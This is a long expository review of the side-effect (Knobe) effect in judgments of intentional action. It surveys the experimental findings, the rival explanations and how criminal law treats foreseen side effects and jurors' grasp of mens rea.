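To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that attitudes range from −10 (completely opposed) to +10 (completely in favour), with the indifferent chairman at 0. People think that anyone should be somewhat against harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it, so the default is −3 for harm and +3 for help. Suppose also that "intentionally" requires an attitude at least 1 point above the default, and that "in favour" requires one at least 3 points above it.

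| Side effect | Default | Agent's attitude | Distance from default | "Intentionally" (needs +1) | "In favour" (needs +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, and he doesn't care | −3 | 0 | +3 | Yes | Only just |
| Harm, and he regrets it | −3 | −3 | 0 | Just short | No |
| Neutral, and he doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | Just short | No |
| Help, and he doesn't care | +3 | 0 | −3 | No | No |

The indifferent chairman has the same attitude in both stories, but it is 3 points above the default in the harm story and 3 points below it in the help story. In the harm story, regret lowers his attitude to the default. Hindriks objects that people do not say an indifferent agent is in favour of a harm. In the coffee story, for instance, the average rating was 3.8 out of 7. But in the model each word can have its own threshold, and we should expect a rating near the midpoint for an agent who only just reaches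 the threshold for "in favour".

This account does not depend on blame. Knobe points out that people can decide what attitude anyone should have towards harming the environment before they know what the chairman did.

The model also predicts the reverse pattern for "opposed". To test this, Pettit and Knobe told 56 students about a chief executive who rejects a policy only because it would reduce profits. The policy would also have helped the environment in one version and harmed it in the other. The students agreed more strongly that he was opposed to helping the environment (3.4 out of 7) than that he was opposed to harming it (2.3). The difference was in the predicted direction but only just reached the usual level of statistical significance.

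Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the model. A man presses random keys on a bomb's keypad, with a one in ten million chance of entering the right code. He desperately wants to defuse the bomb in one version and to detonate it in the other. The 37 students agreed equally in both versions that he wanted to succeed, but they agreed more that he intended to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he intended to defuse it (3.8). A moving default for attitudes can't easily explain this, since he favours the outcome as strongly as anyone could in both versions. Pettit and Knobe admit that their model did not predict the result, and they expected a later experiment to refute the model.

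### Costs accepted for a benefit

Machery thinks the side-effect effect may have nothing to do with morality. According to his trade-off hypothesis, people call the harm intentional because they see it as a downside that the chairman accepts in return for profit. They don't see the help as a downside, so they don't have this reason to call it intentional.

Machery tested this without a moral issue by giving 126 students a story about Joe, who is thirsty and wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more. In the other, it comes in a free commemorative cup. Joe says he doesn't care about the dollar or the cup and just wants the biggest smoothie. Of those who read about the dollar, 95% said he paid it intentionally, while 45% of those who read about the cup said he got it intentionally. Most people judged both actions neutral rather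 than blameworthy or praiseworthy.

Paying the extra dollar, however, is a means to getting the drink. If Joe were a dollar short, he would have to find one, just as the woman with the drill would look for another bit if hers snapped. Machery replies that it is simplest to suppose people see both the dollar and the environmental harm as costs. But because paying is part of Joe's plan, people have a good reason to call it intentional even if costs play no special role.

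In Machery's second test, which used a side effect, John can divert a runaway trolley to save five workmen. Diverting it also kills a workman on another track in one version and saves a dog in the other. Of the students asked about intention, 56% said that John intentionally caused the workman's death, and 23% said that he intentionally saved the dog. Among other students, 81% agreed that causing the death was appropriate, and 93% agreed that saving the dog was. Machery concluded that morality could not explain the difference in judgments of intention.

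This does not follow, because a death can be a bad outcome even when it is right to accept it. The stories also differ in that John says he doesn't care at all about saving the dog, but says nothing about his feelings towards the workman.

Machery has better evidence in an earlier story by Knobe and Mendlow. Susan, the president of a computer company, approves a programme that will raise sales in Massachusetts and lower sales in New Jersey by a slightly smaller amount. Although nobody does anything wrong, 75% of people said that she lowered the New Jersey sales intentionally. Knobe accepts this result and extends his theory to outcomes that are bad in a non-moral way. The story shows that a side effect doesn't have to be immoral for people to call it intentional, but it doesn't show whether they respond to a loss because it is bad or because someone accepts it to gain something else.

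Regret helps to separate these possibilities. The city planner feels terrible about unemployment but accepts it in order to reduce pollution, and most people deny that he causes it intentionally. A similar problem arises for a terrorist in another story by Knobe and Mendlow. He wants a bomb to kill the Americans in a nightclub, but defuses it because his son is there too. He regards saving the Americans as a bad side effect, yet Cova's review of the evidence in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* reports that only 23% of participants said he saved them intentionally.

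The terrorist's case refutes the trade-off hypothesis only if the hypothesis is about what the agent sees as a cost. Machery leaves open whether the agent or the reader must see it that way. If the reader must, the hypothesis survives, since most readers do not see saving lives as a cost. It would then be much closer to Knobe's theory, because the reader's own values would determine the answer.

### Broken norms and a bad law

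The philosopher Richard Holton explains the effect by a difference between breaking norms and following them. As Cova summarises his view, someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone follows a norm intentionally only if it guides him, so that he would have acted differently if the norm had required something else. In the harm case, the chairman knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment. In the help case, he does what a norm recommends but would have started the programme anyway, so he does not follow the norm intentionally.

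A story about a bad law can separate breaking a norm from doing something morally bad. In one that Knobe published in 2007, a company chairman in Nazi Germany plans some organisational changes. Depending on the version, his vice-president tells him that the changes will either conform to or violate a racial identification law, which helps the government find people and send them to concentration camps. The chairman doesn't care about the law either way.

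Hindriks reports that 81% of people said he violated the law intentionally, while only 30% said he conformed to it intentionally. Holton's account predicts this result, provided that the law is the relevant norm. If people responded only to what they themselves thought bad, they should have said the opposite.

But a person who conforms to this law also knowingly breaks the moral norm against helping the Nazis to persecute people. Holton's account would then class what he does as intentional under a different description. Because the experiment's question was about the law, readers may have judged the chairman by it even though they despised it.

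Pettit and Knobe mention another possible defence of Knobe's view. People may react quickly and unconsciously to the breaking of a law before they consider whether the law is just, and this reaction may affect their judgment of intention. This defence makes the theory harder to test, because asking people for their considered opinion no longer shows researchers which moral judgment matters.

Regret is a more serious problem for Holton. The city planner knows he is causing a harm that people normally ought to avoid, and his regret doesn't change this. If knowingly breaking a norm were enough, most people would say he caused the unemployment intentionally.

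### Ignoring a reason not to act

Hindriks thinks researchers should look at what the agent believes. Acting intentionally means acting in a certain frame of mind, so the moral values of the person judging should not settle whether someone acted intentionally. On his account, the chairman realises that the harm is a reason not to start the programme, but goes ahead because he doesn't care. Hindriks holds that ignoring such a reason is enough to make the harm intentional. The help is not a reason against starting the programme, so the chairman does not ignore one when he goes ahead.

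This explains several results that are hard to explain on other accounts. The regretful city planner takes the reason against his plan seriously, though he decides other reasons outweigh it. The terrorist also takes the reason against his action seriously, and thinks carefully before saving the Americans. The chairman in Nazi Germany has a reason to obey the law, at least from his own point of view, and he ignores that reason when he breaks the law. But regret does not always change people's judgments, since Hindriks mentions two other moral stories in which people judged regretful and indifferent agents about equally.

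Cova tested Hindriks's account by giving the agent moral beliefs that most readers would reject. Joe has grown up believing that only white people should live, but he doesn't care what happens to people who aren't white. He diverts a trolley to save five white workmen, which also kills a black workman in one version and saves him in the other. Joe thinks he should be glad about the death or sorry about the rescue, but he feels neither. By his own standards, the rescue is a reason not to divert the trolley, and he ignores that reason. The account therefore predicts that people will call the rescue more intentional than the death.

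The 83 people included in the analysis did the opposite. Their average rating for "intentionally" was 4.3 out of 7 for the death and 3.1 for the rescue. The rating for the death is too close to the midpoint to rule out that people were undecided on average. They only partly agreed that Joe saw the rescue as a reason against acting (3.8). They agreed even less that he saw the death as one (2.2), so Hindriks's account doesn't explain why the death seemed more intentional.

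Cova then asked people about the original chairman. They firmly denied that he saw harming the environment as a reason not to start the programme (1.7 out of 7), and they gave a similar answer about helping it (1.9). If people don't think he recognised a reason against the harm, his ignoring such a reason can't be why they call the harm intentional.

This test isn't quite decisive. The statement was that the chairman thought the harm "counted as" a reason, and readers may have disagreed because the harm plainly didn't matter to him. Hindriks requires only that the chairman realise at some level that it should make him pause, perhaps because other people care about the environment. Readers were more willing to say that the chairman thought he would be blameworthy for the harm (3.3) than for the help (1.8). This is some evidence that they think he knows how others see his decision, although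 both averages are below the midpoint.

The same participants said what attitude the chairman *should* have had, and their answers fit the moving default. They agreed that he should have wanted to help the environment (5.0) and should have been reluctant to harm it (5.3). The less they thought he should have wanted the outcome, the more intentional they called it (r = −0.80). However, much of this correlation comes from combining the harm and help conditions, as with Knobe's correlation between blame and intention.

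### What the harm reveals about the chairman

Morality may instead affect judgments of intention only indirectly, by changing what people infer about the chairman's mind. The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposed in 2010 that people ask whether an outcome fits the agent's lasting values and principles, which he called the deep self. A man who says he doesn't care about harming the environment seems to have values hostile to it, so the harm fits those values while the help conflicts with them.

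The psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo also published an account based on inference in 2010. They argued that we learn more about someone's mind when they break a norm than when they follow one, because people follow norms for all sorts of reasons. Imagine 100 chairmen, half of whom care about the environment. All 100 would start a profitable programme that helps it. Suppose the 50 who don't care would also start one that harms it, but only 10 of those who care would. Learning that a chairman started the helpful programme doesn't change the 50% chance that he doesn't care, but learning that he started the harmful one raises it to 83%.

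This account fits the children's story about the bunny, where breaking an invented rule made the outcome seem more intentional even though nobody was upset. It may also help explain the results from Samoa. The moving default doesn't obviously explain why people there would say that an indifferent chief helped intentionally, since they presumably think a chief should want to help. An inference account could explain their answer if they expect a chief to have good intentions and don't fully believe him when he says he doesn't care.

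Readers evidently interpret the chairman's attitude differently in the two stories, even though he says in both that he does not care. They are more likely to say that he wanted the harm than that he wanted the help. In Cova's study, they also thought him more reluctant to help than to harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent's character matters. Knobe describes an unpublished experiment by Keys and Pizarro in which some people learned that the chairman was generally nice and others that he was nasty. This changed how much they blamed him but had no significant overall effect on what they called intentional. In the British experiment with 24 stories, people called harm more intentional when the agent was unpleasant.

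If inferred attitudes explain the whole effect, it should disappear when people attribute the same attitudes to both chairmen. Guglielmo and Malle came close to testing this by writing a help story in which the chairman is happy to help the environment. According to Cova, people rated his desire to help at 3.7, almost the same as the desire to harm of the chairman in the usual harm story (3.6). But 56% said the happy chairman helped intentionally, while 87% said the usual chairman harmed intentionally. Cova and other researchers have since found a similar difference.

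The remaining gap of 31 points is about half as large as the gap in Knobe's first experiment, so attitudes seem to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it. Chairmen matched on desire may still differ in other ways, such as in their deeper values. This result is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation based on desire alone than against Sripada's.

The result is also awkward for Pettit and Knobe, who think that people judge desire, too, by comparing an attitude with a moving default. If the default is the same for desire as for intentional action, equal ratings for desire mean that both chairmen are equally far above it. With the earlier numbers, a helper would need an attitude of +6 to be 3 points above his default, as the indifferent harmer is. Both outcomes should then seem equally intentional. Pettit and Knobe can reply that different words may use different scales,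 as they explicitly allow, but their model then explains less of why "intentionally" shows such a large asymmetry.

### How much the reader cares

Another way to test these accounts is to keep the chairman the same and compare readers with different values. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, did this by measuring how much Chinese university students, rather than the agent, cared about the outcome.

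In the first experiment, students chose which of nine harmful events they would care about most and least. Each then read a story about each of the two topics, with either harmful or helpful side effects. For the topic they cared about most, 55% said the agent intended the harm and 8% said he intended the help. For the topic they cared about least, the figures were 22% and 24%, so the asymmetry disappeared.

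Each topic had its own story, which weakens this comparison. Almost half the students cared most about losing their own job opportunities, and half cared least about relations between two companies. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving 81 students both versions of the chairman case. These students also ranked the nine events by how much they cared about each, which showed how highly they placed the environment.

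| Student's concern for the environment | Number of students | Said he intended the harm | Said he intended the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| Moderate | 50 | 34% | 6% |
| High | 16 | 63% | 6% |

The low and high groups are small, so the percentages are rough, and the ranking shows only how much students cared about the environment compared with the other topics. But the trend for harm was statistically reliable, and everyone read about the same chairman. Overall, 36% said he intended the harm, far fewer than in most studies. One reason may be that the question uses "intend" in the researchers' English translation. English speakers are also less willing to say that the chairman "intended" the harm than that he caused it "intentionally".

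These results fit the idea of a moving default well. Someone who cares about the environment will expect others to care too, and so will set a lower default for harming it. Knobe cites a related experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which people with different moral views about harming the environment disagreed about whether the chairman acted intentionally. Inference accounts can explain both findings only if readers who care more also attribute a worse attitude to the chairman. They may well do so, but Liao and colleagues did not ask them about his attitude.

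### Is morality part of the concept?

The accounts disagree about how morality affects the judgment. On some accounts, it helps set the standard people use to decide whether an outcome was intentional. On others, it affects only what people believe about the agent's mind, and the standard they apply to those beliefs has nothing to do with morality. If the second view is right, two people who agreed completely about the chairman's state of mind would agree about whether he acted intentionally, even if they disagreed about whether harming the environment is wrong.

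The happy chairman case is the best evidence that the standard itself changes, since matching the two men's desires did not remove the asymmetry. The racist bystander case also supports this, because readers followed their own values rather than his. But the bad law case counts against a simple version of this view, because people's answers did not follow their considered opinion of what was good or bad. A standard that depends on whichever norm a story brings to mind would fit all three results, but nobody measured which norm readers were thinking of.

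Even if morality affects the standard, "intentionally" need not be a moral word. Cova illustrates this with a study he ran with the philosopher Paul Égré, in which a fire breaks out in a school with ten children inside, and five die and five survive. Most people agreed that many children died but denied that many survived, though the numbers were equal. Morality evidently affects how many count as "many", but the word still describes quantity. In the same way, "intentionally" could still describe the agent's state of mind. This would answer Hindriks's worry that Knobe has changed the subject, though it would mean giving up Hindriks's stricter claim that the judge's values should play no part.

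Knobe argues that the influence of morality on these judgments isn't an error, because researchers have repeatedly tried to remove some distorting factor and the effect has remained. *Putting normativity in its proper place* (2010), a reply to Knobe, rejects his choice between seeing people as moralists and seeing them as biased scientists. It distinguishes the purpose of a judgment from the steps by which people reach it. People might use norms as evidence while trying only to explain and predict behaviour, in which case relying on morality would be rational.

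Machery doubts that experiments can settle whether people are mistaken when they call the harm intentional, because the answer depends on what it takes to have a concept. On one theory, every inference people make with a concept is part of having it, so even the influence of emotion or politeness would be included. On a second, only some inferences are part of having it, and philosophers disagree about which. On a third, having a concept depends on a connection with the things it refers to and not on how people use it, so no pattern of answers could show what the concept is. Two researchers could therefore agree on why people call the harm intentional and still disagree about whether doing so is a mistake.

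## Does "intentionally" have more than one meaning?

Knobe, Machery, Holton and Hindriks each look for a single rule that people follow when they call a side effect intentional, but people may not all understand the word in the same way. Suppose the man next door asks the woman with the drill whether she woke him intentionally. She could honestly say no, because waking him was not part of her aim, and he could honestly insist that she did, because she knew he would wake and drilled anyway. On the multiple-senses view, neither is mistaken. Some uses of "intentionally" require a motive, while others require only that the agent foresaw the outcome. The Simple View and Bentham's account would then each describe one meaning of the word.

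### Three patterns of answers

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski proposed this view in 2007, after giving the same participants both versions of the chairman case. Feltz reports in *The Knobe Effect* that roughly a third said the chairman acted intentionally in both stories, and another third said he did so in neither. Only the remaining third gave the usual answers, that the harm was intentional and the help was not. *Experimental philosophy and individual differences* treats this as one of many findings in which a sizeable minority disagrees with the majority.

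In their written explanations, participants who thought the chairman acted intentionally said that he foresaw the outcome, while those who disagreed said that he didn't want it. Nichols and Ulatowski concluded that there are two concepts of intentional action, one based on knowledge and the other on motive. They suggested that people in the last third are flexible, and that the outcome affects which interpretation they choose.

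The reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chairman's foresight and his lack of desire are the two most obvious facts about his state of mind. Someone who has already answered yes or no can easily cite one of them as justification. The groups are also probably not usually so equal in size. By the earlier estimate from the German survey, at least 83% of people would give the usual pair of answers, compared with a third of Nichols and Ulatowski's participants. Reading the stories together may encourage people to give the same answer to both.

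The chairman always has foresight and never has the desire. His case can therefore show that some people think foresight is enough and that others think desire is necessary, but it leaves open whether desire would be enough without foresight. To fill this gap, Cushman and Mele added stories about people who want an outcome but don't believe they will bring it about, like the typist who doubts that he is making ten carbon copies. Almost everyone thought desire was enough in these stories, and people disagreed only about foresight without desire.

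Cushman and Mele concluded that people have at least two concepts of intentional action, and they suspected a third. The table shows how someone using each concept would answer.

| Rule | Foresees harm, doesn't want it | Foresees help, doesn't want it | Wants the outcome, doesn't expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight is enough, and so is desire | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Desire is necessary | Not intentional | Not intentional | Intentional |
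| Desire is necessary, unless the act is morally bad | Intentional | Not intentional | Intentional |

Only the last rule produces the side-effect effect. Cushman and Mele counted it as half a concept, because the exception for bad acts could be either part of what some people mean by "intentionally" or a bias in how they apply the second rule.

Some of their evidence came from the order of the stories. Each participant read 16, of which 13 had morally neutral or good side effects. People rated the chairman's harm as much more intentional when it was among the first four stories than among the last five. Contrast with the harmless stories does not explain the lower ratings, because it should, if anything, make the harm seem worse. Cushman and Mele propose that judging harmless side effects leads people to think that foresight isn't enough to make an act intentional, and that they then apply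 this to the harm as well. In support of this, people who said neither chairman acted intentionally judged the non-moral stories in the same way as people who showed the side-effect effect, so the two groups seemed to differ only about bad acts. But Sytsma and colleagues point out that the order of the stories did not remove the asymmetry.

Alessandro Lanteri extended this work to stories in which readers think the agent neither wanted nor expected the outcome. Many people still called the outcome intentional, which none of the rules in the table allows. Lanteri thought many of these answers followed a further rule and many others were biased, so he argued for three and a half concepts. But a theory that adds a concept whenever a new pattern appears can fit almost any set of answers. The theory would be more convincing if people who followed a rule in one set of stories also followed it in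 another.

### Different people, or different uses?

A word can have more than one meaning in two ways. Different people may mean different things by it, as when some English speakers use "dinner" for the midday meal and others for the evening meal. Or the same person may use it in two senses, as with "day", which can mean twenty-four hours or only the hours of daylight. "Intentionally" could have more than one meaning in either of these ways.

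If "intentionally" is like "dinner", meaning different things to different people, the multiple-senses view explains none of the asymmetry. Knobe's experiment assigned the stories at random, so people who require a motive should have been about equally common in both conditions, as should people who require only foresight. The first group would say no to either story and the second would say yes, so the percentage saying yes would be about the same for harm and help. Differences between people can explain why some participants disagreed with the majority, but the gap between the conditions must come from people whose answer depends on the story.

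The alternative is that people switch between senses. Cushman and Mele's order effect supports this to some extent, because people rated the same story differently depending on what they had just read. So do the participants in Sytsma and colleagues' study who agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe argues that when a thought experiment provokes strong intuitions on both sides, the conflict is mostly within individuals, not between them. But his argument is about thought experiments in general, and feeling conflicted is not quite what we would expect with a word that has two senses. Nobody feels torn about whether a day lasts twenty-four hours, even though "day" can also mean only the hours of daylight.

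Feltz and the psychologist Edward Cokely looked for lasting differences between people. In 2007, they reported that the order of the harm and help stories affected women's answers but not men's. Feltz suggests that men and women may use different concepts, interpret the stories differently or reach their judgments by different processes. However, the German survey found only weak evidence of a gender difference, so the 2007 result should be treated with some caution.

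Feltz and Cokely also reported in 2009 that answers about the chairman varied with how extraverted people were. If what people mean by "intentionally" varied with a lasting trait, that would support the comparison with "dinner". But the much larger German survey found no detectable relation between personality and the size of the gap. A trait could also affect how people react to the chairman without affecting what they mean by the word.

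In a doctoral thesis, Papadopoulos found some evidence that people who are better at working out what others think and feel show a larger side-effect effect, even after accounting for general intelligence. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from misunderstanding the chairman. It fits the idea that people infer something about his attitude from his willingness to do harm, and that some people are better at this than others.

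Feltz doubts that surveys alone can determine whether people have one concept, several concepts or different ways of reaching a judgment. He recommends having people think aloud as they answer, and measuring how long they take. Surveys are hard to interpret here because a single concept can also produce three groups. In the earlier illustration of Pettit and Knobe's model, "intentionally" requires an attitude at least 1 point above the default, and the indifferent chairman is 3 points above it for harm and 3 points below it for help. Suppose people set this requirement differently. Someone who requires 5 points above the default will say no to both stories, and someone who accepts anything down to 5 points below it will say yes to both. Nobody will say yes only to the help story, which is the one pattern missing from Nichols and Ulatowski's three groups.

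People similarly disagree about how tall a man must be to count as tall, but we don't conclude that "tall" has two meanings. Participants' written reasons fit two meanings of "intentionally" somewhat better than one, because participants cited different facts about the chairman rather than different amounts of the same thing.

### Choosing the best description

If "intentionally" sometimes just means "knowingly", people may stop using it for the chairman once they can say "knowingly" instead. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) tested this in the last two of the six studies in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*. Participants chose between several descriptions of what the agent did, and they rarely chose the one that said he brought about the bad side effect intentionally. According to Guglielmo, they said instead that he did so knowingly, and the pattern was the same for harm and help.

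A yes-or-no question about whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally doesn't let people answer that he did it knowingly. To someone who thinks he knew about the damage but did not aim at it, "no" may sound as if the damage were an accident, so they may say "yes" only because it is closer to what they think. Guglielmo and Malle concluded that people do distinguish between doing something knowingly and doing it intentionally, even when the act is immoral, and that blame does not distort their judgments of intention.

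However, choosing the best description is different from deciding whether a description is true. Most people would agree that a robin is an animal, but given the options "animal", "bird" and "robin", they would choose "robin". Similarly, someone can choose "knowingly" for the chairman and still think that he acted intentionally. "Knowingly" is also the safest choice, because the vice-president tells the chairman what will happen. When Sytsma and colleagues let people agree that he knowingly harmed the environment before asking whether he did so intentionally, nobody accepted "knowingly" and rejected "intentionally".

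The help story is also a problem for Guglielmo and Malle's conclusion. People say the chairman knowingly helped the environment, just as they say he knowingly harmed it. If people said yes to "intentionally" only because "knowingly" wasn't available, most should say yes to both stories. Instead, they say yes to the harm and no to the help. The choice task removes this asymmetry but doesn't explain why it appears in the simpler yes-or-no question. And since people rarely choose "intentionally" for the harm, they could hardly choose it less often for the help.

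In their first four studies, Guglielmo and Malle varied how much the agent wanted the outcome. In both moral and non-moral cases, people were more likely to judge that he intended the outcome when he wanted it more. People also judged breaking a dress code more intentional than following one, so breaking a norm affected their judgments even when the norm wasn't a moral one.

Researchers disagree about what these studies show. Guglielmo compares a chairman who is reluctant to harm with one who is happy to help, and reports that people judged the two actions equally intentional. Cova relies on the comparison between the happy helper and the usual harmer, where the asymmetry remained even though their desires were matched. Cova's comparison is the better test of whether desire explains the effect, because the reluctant chairman presumably wants to harm less than the happy chairman wants to help.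 If people call both outcomes intentional equally often, they are still treating harm and help differently, since they require less desire for harm. Cova adds that in later studies with matched attitudes, the remaining difference depended statistically on what attitude people thought the chairman ought to have.

### Why would a bad outcome change the meaning?

If people switch between two senses of "intentionally", something must lead them to think of foresight when the chairman does harm and of motive when he helps. This may be because after a harm we usually ask whether the person could have avoided it, which depends on what he knew, while after a benefit we ask whether he deserves thanks, which depends on what he was trying to do.

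The multiple-senses view is very close to Knobe's early theory. Knobe proposed a single concept with different tests for good and bad outcomes, while on the multiple-senses view there are two concepts, and the outcome determines which one people use. To test which theory is right, researchers could explain both senses to people who gave the usual answers. If the word has two senses, these people should agree that the chairman also helped the environment intentionally in the sense that requires only foresight, whereas if it has one, they should still deny this.

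The effect of regret is hard to explain with a simple version of the switch between senses. Feltz describes an experiment by the philosopher Steven Sverdlik about Jones, who mows his lawn early in the morning, knowing that he will wake his neighbours. People rated waking them as less intentional when Jones regretted it than when the story did not mention regret. Jones foresees the same bad outcome in both versions, so if badness alone made people use the foresight sense, his regret should make no difference. Defenders of the multiple-senses view have to add that regret makes people think of motive again.

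Other cases in Feltz's review make it harder still to say what causes the switch:

- Most people say that the president of the computer company lowered her New Jersey sales intentionally. But when Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian asked about the side effect directly, most said that it wasn't bad.
- In two stories by Nadelhoffer, a driver shakes a man off his car and kills him. When a thief did this to a policeman, 37% said that he killed him intentionally, compared with 10% when the victim was a carjacker. Both stories end in a death, but the average rating for blame was 5.1 out of 6 in the first and 2.0 in the second.
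- In another of Nadelhoffer's stories, Jason helps a friend with an essay for a contest that both have entered. He isn't concerned that this will lower his own chances, and 55% said that he lowered them intentionally and deserved praise.

People can thus call a side effect intentional when they don't think it is bad or when they admire the agent, and they often won't call it intentional when someone dies. Saying that people use the foresight sense in some of these cases and the motive sense in others describes their answers but doesn't predict them. To predict them, we would have to explain what makes people switch senses, and the possible explanations are again blame, costs, broken norms and expected attitudes.

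Two senses of "intentionally" also cannot explain the asymmetries that Knobe and others found with words such as "decided" and "knew". But a second sense could help explain why the asymmetry is larger for "intentionally" than for "knew". If "intentionally" can mean either "knowingly" or "on purpose", people who find it easier to say that the chairman knew about, wanted or decided on the harm have two ways to agree that he harmed the environment intentionally.

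## How does the law treat foreseen side effects, and do jurors and judges follow it?

In ordinary conversation, little harm comes from one person using "intentionally" to mean "on purpose" and another using it to mean "knowingly". In a criminal court, the difference can determine which crime a defendant is guilty of. Most American states have adopted or drawn heavily on the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, published in 1962. Section 2.02 distinguishes four kinds of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. For the result of someone's conduct, they require the following:

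| State of mind | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it |

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a bird hunter. If he shoots over another person's head and kills her by mistake, he is reckless. If he shoots through her to hit the bird, he kills her knowingly, although he only wants the bird.

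In both stories the chairman has knowledge but not purpose, because he has heard a definite forecast but his conscious object is profit. Neither definition depends on whether the result is good or bad, so the classification is the same for harm and help. Recklessness does involve a value judgment, because the risk must be unjustifiable. If the vice-president had said only that the programme *might* affect the environment, the chairman could have been reckless about harming it but not about helping it.

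Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, argue that the side-effect effect matters in court even though people are not prosecuted for helpful side effects, because the problem arises among harmful ones. If jurors call a harm intentional merely because the defendant foresaw it, they fail to distinguish purpose from knowledge.

### When the distinction decides a case

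The distinction between purpose and knowledge often doesn't affect the verdict. Under the code, someone who acts purposely or knowingly also has the mental state needed for any crime that requires only recklessness. Murder includes both purposeful and knowing killings, so the hunter who shoots through his victim is guilty of it. Most states also treat killings caused by extremely callous recklessness as murder.

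The distinction matters when the law requires purpose. Suppose an employer adopts a hiring rule to save money, knowing that it will exclude more women than men. If a statute forbids only purposeful discrimination, he has not broken it. But a juror who judges him as most people judge the chairman would say that he excluded the women intentionally. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that side effects are central to nearly all the discriminatory-intent cases that the legal scholar Julia Kobick discusses.

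The wording of a statute can make this mistake more likely. Pennsylvania's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" where the *Model Penal Code* uses "purposely". Under the Pennsylvania statute, a person causes a result intentionally only if causing it is their "conscious object", so the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, although most people say he did.

### Counting foresight as intention

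Some legal systems instead count a result as intended if the person was certain it would follow. This is often called oblique intention, a term that goes back to Bentham. Suppose a man blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He doesn't want the crew to die and would be relieved if they survived, but he knows they won't. It would seem absurd to acquit him of murder because their deaths were no use to him. Under the American code, he is guilty because murder includes knowing killings. Where murder requires intention, courts can reach the same verdict by treating the deaths he foresaw as intended.

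English judges have disagreed about how certain the outcome must be. In *Hyam*, a case from the 1970s, a woman set fire to another woman's house and killed that woman's two daughters. She said she had only meant to frighten their mother. According to Oxford University Press's study notes, it was enough in *Hyam* for death or serious injury to be highly probable, but in *Nedrick* (1986) the Court of Appeal required virtual certainty.

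In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the father recognised a "substantial risk" of serious injury. According to e-lawresources' summary, the House of Lords held that this test made the definition of murder too wide and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. When a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, jurors may find that he intended to do so only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this.

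Even then, they don't have to find that he intended it. In a later case summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the court held that under *Woollin*, foreseeing a virtually certain death is not the same as intending it. This leaves jurors some discretion, which they could use to make the kind of moral judgment people seem to make about the chairman.

Australia's federal criminal code is more definite. A person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Applying these definitions to the chairman gives the following answers:

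| Standard | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, purpose | No | No |
| *Model Penal Code*, knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania, "intentionally" | No | No |
| Australian federal code, intention | Yes | Yes |
| Most people in Knobe's experiment, "intentionally" | Yes | No |

The definition of purpose gives the same answers as the Simple View, and the Australian definition gives the same answers as Bentham's account. None of the legal definitions produces the side-effect effect.

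Malle and Nelson object that oblique intention treats a belief about what will happen as if it were an intention. They cite an unpublished student thesis in which 20 groups of undergraduates discussed a version of *Hyam*, and 16 decided that the woman had not killed the daughters intentionally. But she claimed that she had never thought anyone might die, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge foreseen side effects. The chairman experiments are a better test, and they support Malle and Nelson only when participants judge the chairman's intention, not when they judge whether he acted intentionally.

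### Can jurors tell the four states of mind apart?

Legal categories are of limited use if jurors can't tell them apart. In a 1992 study that Shen and colleagues review, Laurence Severance and colleagues asked 46 students at the University of Washington to rank different versions of a harmful act by how much punishment each deserved. The students reliably distinguished only purpose from negligence, and giving them the legal definitions did not help. Paul Robinson and John Darley, however, found that people assigned more punishment for recklessness than for negligence, and still more for knowledge, as the code assumes. But both studies showed participants several versions of the same event, which made the differences unusually obvious.

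Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by writing 150 three-sentence stories about a man named John, five for each of 30 events. In one event, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Only the middle sentence changed between versions, giving John one of the four guilty states of mind or making him blameless. Each participant read one story about each event. In the main experiments, 196 people rated how much punishment John deserved without seeing definitions of the states of mind, 96 did so after reading the definitions once, and 97 could see them throughout. Another 201 people sorted the stories by state of mind, and 150 practised sorting before they rated punishment.

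People mostly punished John in the order the code assumes, with or without the definitions. However, they could not reliably distinguish knowledge from recklessness, even with the definitions. Some of the stories may have been unclear, since nine criminal law professors sorted them with only 84% accuracy.

These results are fairly reassuring about the distinction between purpose and knowledge, but the participants had an easier task than jurors do. The stories stated what John wanted or expected, often in phrases close to the legal definitions, while jurors usually have to infer a defendant's state of mind from conflicting evidence. Shen and colleagues also did not ask whether John had acted intentionally. Someone could think that causing a crash on purpose deserves more punishment than causing one knowingly, and still call both intentional.

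Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, tested whether better wording would help people identify states of mind, using more than 1,600 new participants. Small changes in wording made people significantly better at recognising recklessness. They still found recklessness and knowledge much harder to identify than the other states of mind, and they did not punish knowing and reckless behaviour differently. Ginther and colleagues concluded that people may not see a clear moral difference between foreseeing a harm as practically certain and consciously risking it.

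*Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports that jury-eligible Americans could apply the code's categories largely as the code assumes, with little or no training. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in cases where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge.

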